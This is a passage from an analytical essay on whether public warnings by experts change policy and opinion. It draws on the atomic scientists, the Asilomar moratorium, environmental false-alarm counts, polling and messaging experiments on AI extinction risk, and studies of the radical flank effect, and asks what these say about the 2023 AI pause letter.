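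Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard history of the scientists' movement, gives the scientists' lobbying much of the credit for defeating the May–Johnson bill. Gest calls Szilard one of the leaders in establishing civilian control. But it also helped that Truman lost enthusiasm for the bill and that McMahon wanted a committee of his own. News of Soviet spying in Canada then led Congress to include severe secrecy rules and a formal role for the military in the final Act. The Act also did nothing to stop the United States from building more bombs. The scientists would probably have lobbied even without the 1945 documents, since Hiroshima had suddenly made them famous and the bill threatened their working lives.

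Their hopes for international control came closest to official policy in March 1946, when a State Department committee presented the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Franck's committee had suggested tracking uranium from the mine and diluting bomb material so that nobody could use it quickly. The 1946 plan had a similar aim but went further. It proposed that an international authority run the dangerous work and that the United States release its secrets in stages. Its leading scientific author, Oppenheimer, had advised against a demonstration the year before. Since people who disagreed about Hiroshima arrived at much the same remedy, the resemblance is weak evidence that the Franck Report influenced anyone. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal based on the plan. Perhaps the surprise attack had destroyed the necessary trust, as Franck's committee had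 feared. But Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and a demonstration on a barren island might not have reassured him either.

The next famous warning followed an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, which dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that ten other people, all scientists, had signed, including Albert Einstein shortly before his death. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto urged governments to admit that a world war could no longer serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. It also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Governments went on arming, but the signatories' colleagues were able to act on the call to meet, and did so in July 1957 at Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Szilard and Rabinowitch were among the 22 participants, who came from both sides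 of the Cold War.

The Pugwash conferences continued, and in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Historians credit different causes. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, stresses scientists who carried arms control ideas between the two sides, including through Pugwash. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb*, gives more weight to mass protest. Other causes had little to do with scientists or protesters. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, both wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

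Pugwash's best-known technical contribution was the idea of sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in 1962, but the Soviet and American governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The two countries then carried out more tests underground than they had in the air.

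Rabinowitch and Szilard took part at nearly every stage between the Franck Report and the treaty. Their belief in the danger probably led to both the 1945 documents and the later campaigns, rather than the report itself leading to the treaty. The report may have helped by bringing like-minded people together and giving them practice, but it would be hard to argue that they would have stayed out of the later campaigns without it.

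### A moratorium that scientists observed

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified and contacted Berg. Berg initially saw no real danger in the project, but Mertz gave it up (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg then held off too. In 1973 another of his students worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put animal DNA into bacteria, and other laboratories began asking for the plasmids, the small rings of DNA that made this possible. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of these laboratories were planning the experiment Berg had given up.

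In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated".

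Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided, though not unanimously, that work could resume under strict rules. The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical protection, up to airlocks and showers on the way out. For some experiments, they also required weakened bacteria, of which on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

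Berg and his colleagues had more control over the work they warned about than Szilard did. Berg, Cohen and Boyer asked others to join them in stopping work that they did themselves, and their own laboratories supplied some of the materials. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Szilard had helped to build the bomb, but the Army owned it, and his final petition is dated the day after the first successful test. This difference is clearer than the one usually used to explain the Berg group's success, which is that they made a short, specific request to a fairly small group of people. That can't be the whole explanation, because Szilard asked a single person for one decision.

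The number of actors still matters. In early 1939, Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions so that Germany could not use it. The physicists controlled their own work, but the effort collapsed after one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway.

Berg's colleagues also had something to gain, because a short pause run by scientists might prevent a longer one run by politicians. *Trust in Science*, an article on later calls to ban the editing of inheritable human genes, quotes Berg as recalling a fear that public debate would place "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Legislators proposed controls during the 1970s, but none became law.

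Little money was at stake yet, but that changed quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that in the later race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new rules. When the pause letter came out, the leading AI companies were already in a commercial race and did not depend on a common public funder, and most of the letter's signatories had no power to stop a training run. In these respects the letter resembled Szilard's petition more than Berg's moratorium, the precedent its organisers cited.

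Asilomar was not a complete success either. Critics have long objected that the participants discussed laboratory accidents but not the wider social and ethical questions. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat they posed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The description "universally observed" can therefore apply only to laboratories whose work other scientists could see.

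### How often were the warnings right?

The atomic scientists and Berg are two famous cases. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected many more, mostly about chemicals and pollution. The first volume of its *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of hazards that somebody warned about and nobody acted on in time. The second volume (2013) adds others, including leaded petrol. In 1925 many American experts warned that adding lead to petrol would harm people's health. Manufacturers added it anyway, although an equally effective alcohol additive was available. At the peak in the mid-1970s, cars emitted about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and about the same amount in Europe.

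The 1925 warning about leaded gasoline was correct, but there is little sign that it helped. For several decades, almost nobody outside the industry studied the danger. The phase-out began only after independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

A collection of ignored warnings that came true cannot show how often warnings come true. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency's editors had looked for cases in which precautions proved unnecessary, but found none strong enough for the 2001 volume. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and concluded that only four really were false alarms.

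The figure is right, but it rests on a narrow definition of a false positive. A case counted only if it had led to regulation and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not there. The chapter's full list contains 28 real risks, 32 undecided cases, 11 alarms that no regulator had acted on, seven cases in which critics had considered only part of the risk, and six in which the precaution created a risk of its own. The four false positives are food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and the American swine flu programme of 1976.

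The swine flu warning was the most harmful of the four. After an outbreak among soldiers at a New Jersey army base, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Still, the authors don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what officials knew at the time.

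Four false positives is too low a count for judging warnings rather than regulations. The eleven unregulated alarms include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false positive because no government withdrew the vaccine, but the claim was false and led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. Excluding the undecided and mixed cases leaves 28 real risks and 4 false positives, or one false alarm in eight. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would raise this to 15 in 43, about a third, which is too high because one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

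These fractions don't measure how often warnings turn out false, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation, who picked examples to make their point. The count is better evidence about the critics, who were often wrong, than about people who issue warnings. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects that the definition leaves out anything environmentalists are still campaigning about unless a regulator has acted, and that the "high confidence" threshold is subjective. It also questions the agency's neutrality. The objection to the definition is fair, but it doesn't show that any of the 28 real risks was imaginary.

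### Missing warnings and prevented harms

People are more likely to remember a warning if it came true. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and 20 are right. If historians later write about 18 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 that were wrong, their books will contain 26 warnings, 69% of them right. A reader would conclude that experts' warnings are usually right, when only 20% were. The real numbers are unknown, and lists like those compiled by critics of regulation make warnings seem less reliable by preserving the ones that look silliest.

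A similar bias affects what we know about indirect effects. Historians study Szilard's petition partly because he was already important and went on to campaign for twenty years. Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation and Bill Joy's essay about self-replicating machines also had famous authors. At Oak Ridge, at least 67 people, including Gest, signed their own petition asking for a demonstration before the bomb's unrestricted use. When the National Archives exhibited Szilard's petition in 1989, its checklist mentioned only 70 signers, and Gest had to go through the files to establish that about 150 people had signed one version or another. If half the signatures on one of the best-known petitions of the century could be overlooked, many other warnings must have left no record at all. Those presumably had the fewest effects, so a history of surviving warnings makes warning look more effective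 than it is.

Heeded warnings raise a different problem, because when the harm does not come, it can look as though there was never any danger. The list of 88 supposed false alarms includes the destruction of the ozone layer, which governments had acted to stop. By 1976, no epidemic had escaped from a recombinant DNA laboratory, but this could have been because the precautions worked or because the bacteria were harmless. Scientists found out which by relaxing the rules in stages as they gained experience. The National Library of Medicine recounts that within a few years they judged the dangers minimal. So Berg's warning was probably a false alarm about the hazard, but the precautions were a small burden, and Berg thought that the early caution had helped the technology succeed.

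Sometimes nobody can run that test. The agency's editors suggested studying the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a false alarm. Programmers spent years repairing old software, and very little went wrong. Sceptics note that Italy and other countries that spent far less on repairs also had few problems. But those countries ran much of the same software, which foreign suppliers had already fixed.

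## Do unheeded warnings change what people think and say?

The Army kept Szilard's petition secret until 1958, so the public could not react to it before then. The pause letter made the news immediately, and about two weeks later pollsters asked thousands of Americans whether they agreed with it. Most of those with an opinion did. But a poll taken after a warning can't show by itself that the warning persuaded anyone, and a warning might have effects other than persuasion.

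A warning might change what people believe, such as how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction. It might change salience, so that people who already believed this start to care about it more than about other issues, such as petrol prices. It might also make them willing to act, by signing a petition or voting for a different candidate, or to say publicly what they already believed. Suppose a senator has thought for years that AI companies are reckless but has kept quiet for fear of sounding like a science-fiction fan. She sees a thousand experts' names on a letter and gives a speech. Her beliefs haven't changed, so an anonymous poll of senators would not detect the letter's effect on her. A voter might be persuaded by the same letter but never think about it again, in which case the letter has changed a belief without making the issue more salient.

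### Saying what one already believes

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. The pressure usually weakens as more people speak up, so one person's honesty makes it easier for the next person to be honest.

Suppose ten legislators all privately want to slow AI down. One will say so once one other person has, another once two people have, another once three have, and so on up to ten. Nobody starts, so all ten stay silent. Then an outsider publishes a warning. The legislator who needed one other person now speaks. That makes two people, which is enough for the next legislator to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the legislator who needed three people had needed four, only two of the ten would have spoken, even though the warning and the legislators'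 views about AI would have been the same. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. It also means that an author who expects a warning to fail may not be in a good position to know whether it will.

Publicity matters here as well as information. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that people who will act only if others act need *common knowledge*, which means that each knows something, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. If an expert had sent each of the ten legislators the same confidential memo, each would have learned as much about AI as from an open letter, but none would have known that the other nine had read it. Chwe's best-known example is advertising during the Super Bowl, which suits products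 that people want only if others are buying them too. Viewers learn about the product and that a huge audience has just seen the same ad.

A public list of respected names can therefore embolden people who already agree with it, even if it persuades nobody else. (Publicity works on the refusal too. Everyone could see that the companies had carried on, and that everyone else had seen it.)

There is good experimental evidence that people become more willing to express a view publicly when they learn that others share it, though the evidence concerns immigration rather than safety. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin asked people in strongly Republican states whether the researchers could donate a dollar on their behalf to an anti-immigration group. They reported in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020) that a little over half agreed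 when they expected the choice to stay private, but only about a third did when they thought someone might contact them about it. This gap disappeared among people who had just heard that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, although they had learned only about their neighbours' politics. The same mechanism can also spread views that ought to have stayed unpopular.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) describes a similar process among governments. Campaigners, whom the paper calls norm entrepreneurs, first try to persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard of behaviour. If enough governments adopt it, often about a third of all states, others quickly follow because they want to be respectable. Eventually people stop thinking of the standard as a choice. For example, the campaign against landmines had won over about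 60 states by mid-1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. The paper also notes that campaigners may have to break existing standards of proper behaviour to draw attention to a new one, as the suffragettes did, so early ridicule doesn't necessarily mean a campaign is going badly.

Finnemore and Sikkink say that many new norms never reach the tipping point, and nobody could have told in advance which ones would. In their scheme, the pause letter belongs at the beginning, when a few people are trying to persuade everyone else. An immediate refusal is unsurprising at that stage, but it isn't a sign that the campaign is going well, because a norm that is about to disappear looks much the same then as one that is about to spread.

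One poll bears on whether Americans were hiding their worries about AI. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 for the think tank Rethink Priorities (*US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). They estimated that 9% of the public thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. They also asked respondents to guess that percentage. The guesses were too high, with a median of 13% and an average of 18%, whereas they should have been too low if everyone had been keeping quiet and feeling alone.

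People may have had no hidden worry for the letter to bring out. Or they may attribute to others what they don't like to admit about themselves, in which case real worry was a little higher than 9%. Elsey and Moss say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and people may just be bad at guessing. The letter had also been in the news for two weeks by then, so it could already have corrected any feeling people had of being alone in their worry. And extinction within ten years is an extreme view that most of the letter's signatories did not hold. It would have been more useful to ask how many other people thought AI companies were moving too fast.

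Ordinary people also have little reason to lie to an anonymous web survey about AI. Politicians, civil servants, professors and company staff have reputations to protect, but a national poll reaches almost none of them. If the pause letter did make it easier to speak, as Tegmark claims, polls are a poor way to detect the effect. Speeches, hearings and changes in what company leaders say would be better evidence, though those have many other possible causes.

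### Do extinction warnings change beliefs?

The largest experiments on this question also tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

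Participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs. Depending on the group, all five were about AI destroying humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but their repetition makes them fairly convincing. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance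 after correction for multiple tests. When Hoes and Gilardi tried again with a larger sample, the difference disappeared. Every group, including the one that had just read five headlines about extinction, thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

So the complaint about distraction looks wrong for individual readers. But a reader can rate both dangers highly, while a newspaper has only one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

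A real warning given to a live audience seems to have had a somewhat larger effect, but on an unusual group of people. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

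The change in the median makes the talk sound more persuasive than it was, because people chose between seven broad ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. There was no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people may give polite answers after listening to someone for an hour. The audience also started out about as worried as the average reader would be after a great many headlines. Still, newcomers moved most, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn the general public.

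### From belief to action

Persuading people is easier than getting them to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement saying that AI and automation would destroy jobs and that the government should protect workers. Others read an optimistic or balanced statement, and a control group read none. Participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about what they had read, so the statements got more attention than most open letters do.

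The gloomy statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from close to two thirds. It had no significant effect on whether people were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign one.

The researchers also checked whether people did what they had said they would. About 43% had said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but when the survey gave them the link at the end, about 3% of the sample signed. That is only about one in fourteen of those who had said they would, even though signing took a couple of minutes and required no courage. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer made any detectable difference to the policies they wanted. The American election and the collapse of Germany's government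 had happened in between, and a sample that size might miss a small remaining effect, but most of the effect of a single reading on people's opinions had probably worn off by then.

This experiment was about jobs, and tests that compare messages about jobs and extinction suggest that those about extinction are less compelling. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked highest, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

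The method forces people to choose, which stops them from rating everything as very important. But it measures only how strong the messages are relative to one another, so all of them might move people a good deal, or none might move them at all. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that one badly received line about an AI therapist had dragged down the whole mental-health theme. They wanted to know what would make people sign petitions or contact their representatives, but they measured which messages people preferred. Preference and action can differ widely, as the 43% and 3% in the Change.org experiment show. In their own focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but tended to see job loss as something they were responsible for addressing by retraining, not as a reason for political action.

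Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, described randomly assigning people to read about different harms from AI and then counting how many signed a petition or joined a campaign. The trial involved 3,467 adults in Britain. According to a secondhand account of the results from March 2026, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index has probably been rescaled, so these scores don't show that extinction moved people one seventh as much as the environment did. The same account reports that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, many times the share in the Change.org experiment. The way researchers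 ask for a signature may therefore matter more than the message.

Extinction came last in both comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that it is a poor way to mobilise the average citizen. The results are less consistent on what would work better. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one. Both tests also measured average responses, which can miss a large effect on a few people, and that effect matters for warnings of this kind. A message that persuaded one person in a thousand to spend ten years on the problem and had no effect on the rest would finish last in every one of these tests. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already working on AI safety are unusual in having been moved by warnings of mortal danger.

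### The data-centre votes

In November 2026 Americans voted to restrain AI, in a way, but hardly anyone had asked them to do so to protect humanity. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, across ten states. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), from the American news site Capital B, reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. By comparison, about 300 people came to a London protest that February held by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. It was the group's biggest protest at the time.

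The votes fit the message tests quite well, particularly the British one. They don't show that campaigners should stop talking about extinction and start talking about water, because the two campaigns differ in much more than their message. A data centre is in one place, its neighbours bear some of the harms while most of the benefits go elsewhere, and the town can often refuse it. Nobody in Harwood could vote on whether OpenAI should train another model. Whatever reason they are given, people are more likely to act when they have the power to refuse something than when they can only add their name to a list. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in towns where opponents are already organised, so winning nearly all of them doesn't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

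The demands are different too. If a town keeps a data centre out, the company can build it in the next county, and if every town wins cheaper electricity and cleaner cooling, the company can train the same model with the neighbours' approval. Anyone who thinks the model itself is the danger has gained a delay at most. Even so, voters have now directly restricted the growth of computing power in dozens of places, which is more than the pause letter achieved. Years of alarm about AI may have made them readier to distrust the companies, but the opponents' stated complaints can be explained without it, since people objected to factories' noise and water use long before anyone warned them about superintelligence.

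### Opinion in late 2026

Americans were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story from October, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and the pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), gives a similar figure for protecting workers. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the end of September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. Even so, people worried more about other people using AI to do harm than about AI itself.

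The public doesn't want everything that the sternest warnings demand. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) got a more favourable answer by making the halt conditional. In its survey, just under two thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The institute has an interest in that result, and "until safety is proven" is an easy condition to agree with. But a similar share told the Associated Press's pollsters a year later that AI was moving too fast.

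Worry about extinction from AI has grown mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said in September that AI's risks were very serious.

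If expert warnings had been driving this pattern, one would expect opinion to have moved at least somewhat among both liberals and conservatives. Conservatives had as much chance as liberals to hear about the pause letter, and its most famous signatory, Elon Musk, has since become much more popular with them than with liberals. Liberals seem instead to have come to associate AI with a president who opposes slowing it down and with technology companies they distrust. They may still have got their specific worry about extinction from the warnings, and then had a political reason to voice it.

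### Did the pause letter itself change opinion?

None of these experiments measured the effect of the pause letter. A message test measures how people answer questions minutes after a researcher has them read something. Most people never read the pause letter. They may have seen a headline about it, next to another in which an executive called it silly, and then they saw the companies ignore it. A real letter can also get its organisers invited to a hearing or be repeated by other people for months, which no test captures.

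Polls from the time are closer to the actual event, but most have no earlier poll to compare with. In the survey of 14 April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. YouGov had recently found support of 58% to 61%. The lower figure came from a more neutral question, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter and briefly gave the opposing view of others. Nobody seems to have asked about such a pause before the letter proposed one, so we can't tell whether the letter created that majority or whether it already existed.

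Support for regulation appears to have either risen or fallen after the letter, depending on which earlier poll is used for comparison. Elsey and Moss found that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That was 15 points higher than the support Monmouth University had found for a similar idea three months earlier, in January 2023 (55%). But it was 12 points lower than the support for government regulation in a November 2022 Harris poll for MITRE, a research organisation (82%). Neither comparison shows anything about the letter, because the questions and samples differed and GPT-4 came out in between.

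Changes in salience are a little easier to follow, because Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry twice. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimates that 72% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in April, and 68% in early June. Between the two polls, the Center for AI Safety published its widely reported one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. In the June poll of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who did, was that other problems mattered more. So a majority agreed with the warning within days of its publication, but about two thirds of Americans still worried little or not at all about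 AI's negative effects.

Internet searches give the same impression. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Search figures usually show a term's popularity relative to its own peak, so "near zero" may only mean that the later peak was very high. Even so, the stories of a few families evidently prompted more searches about regulation than two letters signed by leading figures in the field.

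In March 2023, a pollster could have cheaply tested the letter's effect by telling a random half of a sample about it and its signatories, then asking everyone the same questions. YouGov came fairly close to this. It worded its question about a pause in three ways, one of which mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed, and support stayed between 58% and 61% across all three. The wordings also differed in other ways, but if a thousand names strongly influenced what people privately think, the effect should have been visible in these results.

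## Does an extreme demand make moderate demands more acceptable?

Even if the pause letter persuaded nobody to support a pause, it could have helped people who were asking for less by making them look moderate. Most of the historical evidence for this positive radical flank effect concerns radicals who broke the law or frightened people, and an open letter does neither. Campaigners still often treat the effect as established. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication sympathetic to protest, calls the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history".

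### Who paid for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term while studying who gave money to American civil rights groups. He gathered figures on the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, counting gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. The National Urban League was the most moderate, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were the most radical.

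The civil rights movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased donations to the moderates. When radicals appeared, white donors gave to groups they had once called radical, rather than turning against the movement.

The data are poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that Haines had to estimate 46% of the income figures or leave them blank. Haines's argument rests partly on the growing appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, but neither is among the seven groups.

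Perfect financial records would not have settled the matter either, because several explanations fit the same figures. Donors may have given to the NAACP because SNCC alarmed them, or because they saw police dogs attacking marchers on television, which would have raised everybody's income. SNCC's own donors may have moved their money to milder groups when SNCC took up Black Power, which would have helped the moderates without bringing the movement more money. Or the moderates' success may have come first and pushed their rivals towards drastic methods. The timing is also a problem for Haines, since the moderates' income began to rise in 1957 and students founded SNCC only in 1960.

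Haines also argued that radicals helped to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Both laws met old NAACP demands, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. Officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. But a politician who deals with moderates to avoid a riot may not see them as any more reasonable than before. People who only write letters can give politicians an extreme demand to compare with moderate ones, but they can't threaten them, so they may not be able to get the same result even if Haines was right about 1964.

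Studies that compare many movements have found less support for this effect. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, object that most of the positive findings come from studies of single movements, often American ones. They cite William Gamson's random selection of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, in which the presence of a more militant group did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed. Researchers who study a single movement will probably choose a famous one, and famous movements have often had some success.

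### Separating the demand from the method

Simpson and colleagues tested for causation by choosing at random who would read about a radical group. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total.

In the first, 1,116 people read about one animal rights group and then another. Each person saw one of four descriptions of the first group. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it pursued this either with peaceful marches and teach-ins or by blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. The second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, was the same for everyone and held demonstrations with singing and speeches. The researchers wanted to know whether people's opinion of the second group depended on which description of the first they had read.

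The second experiment, with 1,656 people and hypotheses registered in advance, did the same for climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group always lobbied, petitioned and ran training programmes.

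Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second. Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. People also saw the second group as less radical and identified with it more, and in the climate experiment they were more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

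A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the second group in either experiment. In the first, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 72% of the time (P = 0.717). The radical agenda did make people identify more with the second group in that experiment (P = 0.011), but this result did not recur in the climate experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from what a group does than from its stated aims, which it may have written to make itself look good.

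People noticed the radical agenda. In the animal rights experiment, it cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. So an extreme demand can make the group that makes it very unpopular without helping anyone else much.

The extreme demands in the experiments may also have been milder than the extreme tactics. In the climate experiment, stone-throwing raised ratings of how radical the first group's tactics were by 46 points out of 100, while the demand to end fossil fuels within a year raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. A demand that people found as radical as the stone-throwing might have had a larger effect.

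### The combination that matches an open letter

The pause letter was radical only in its agenda, so the overall averages are not the best guide to it. Average support for the second group in each version of the experiments was as follows.

| What the first group was like | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
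| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

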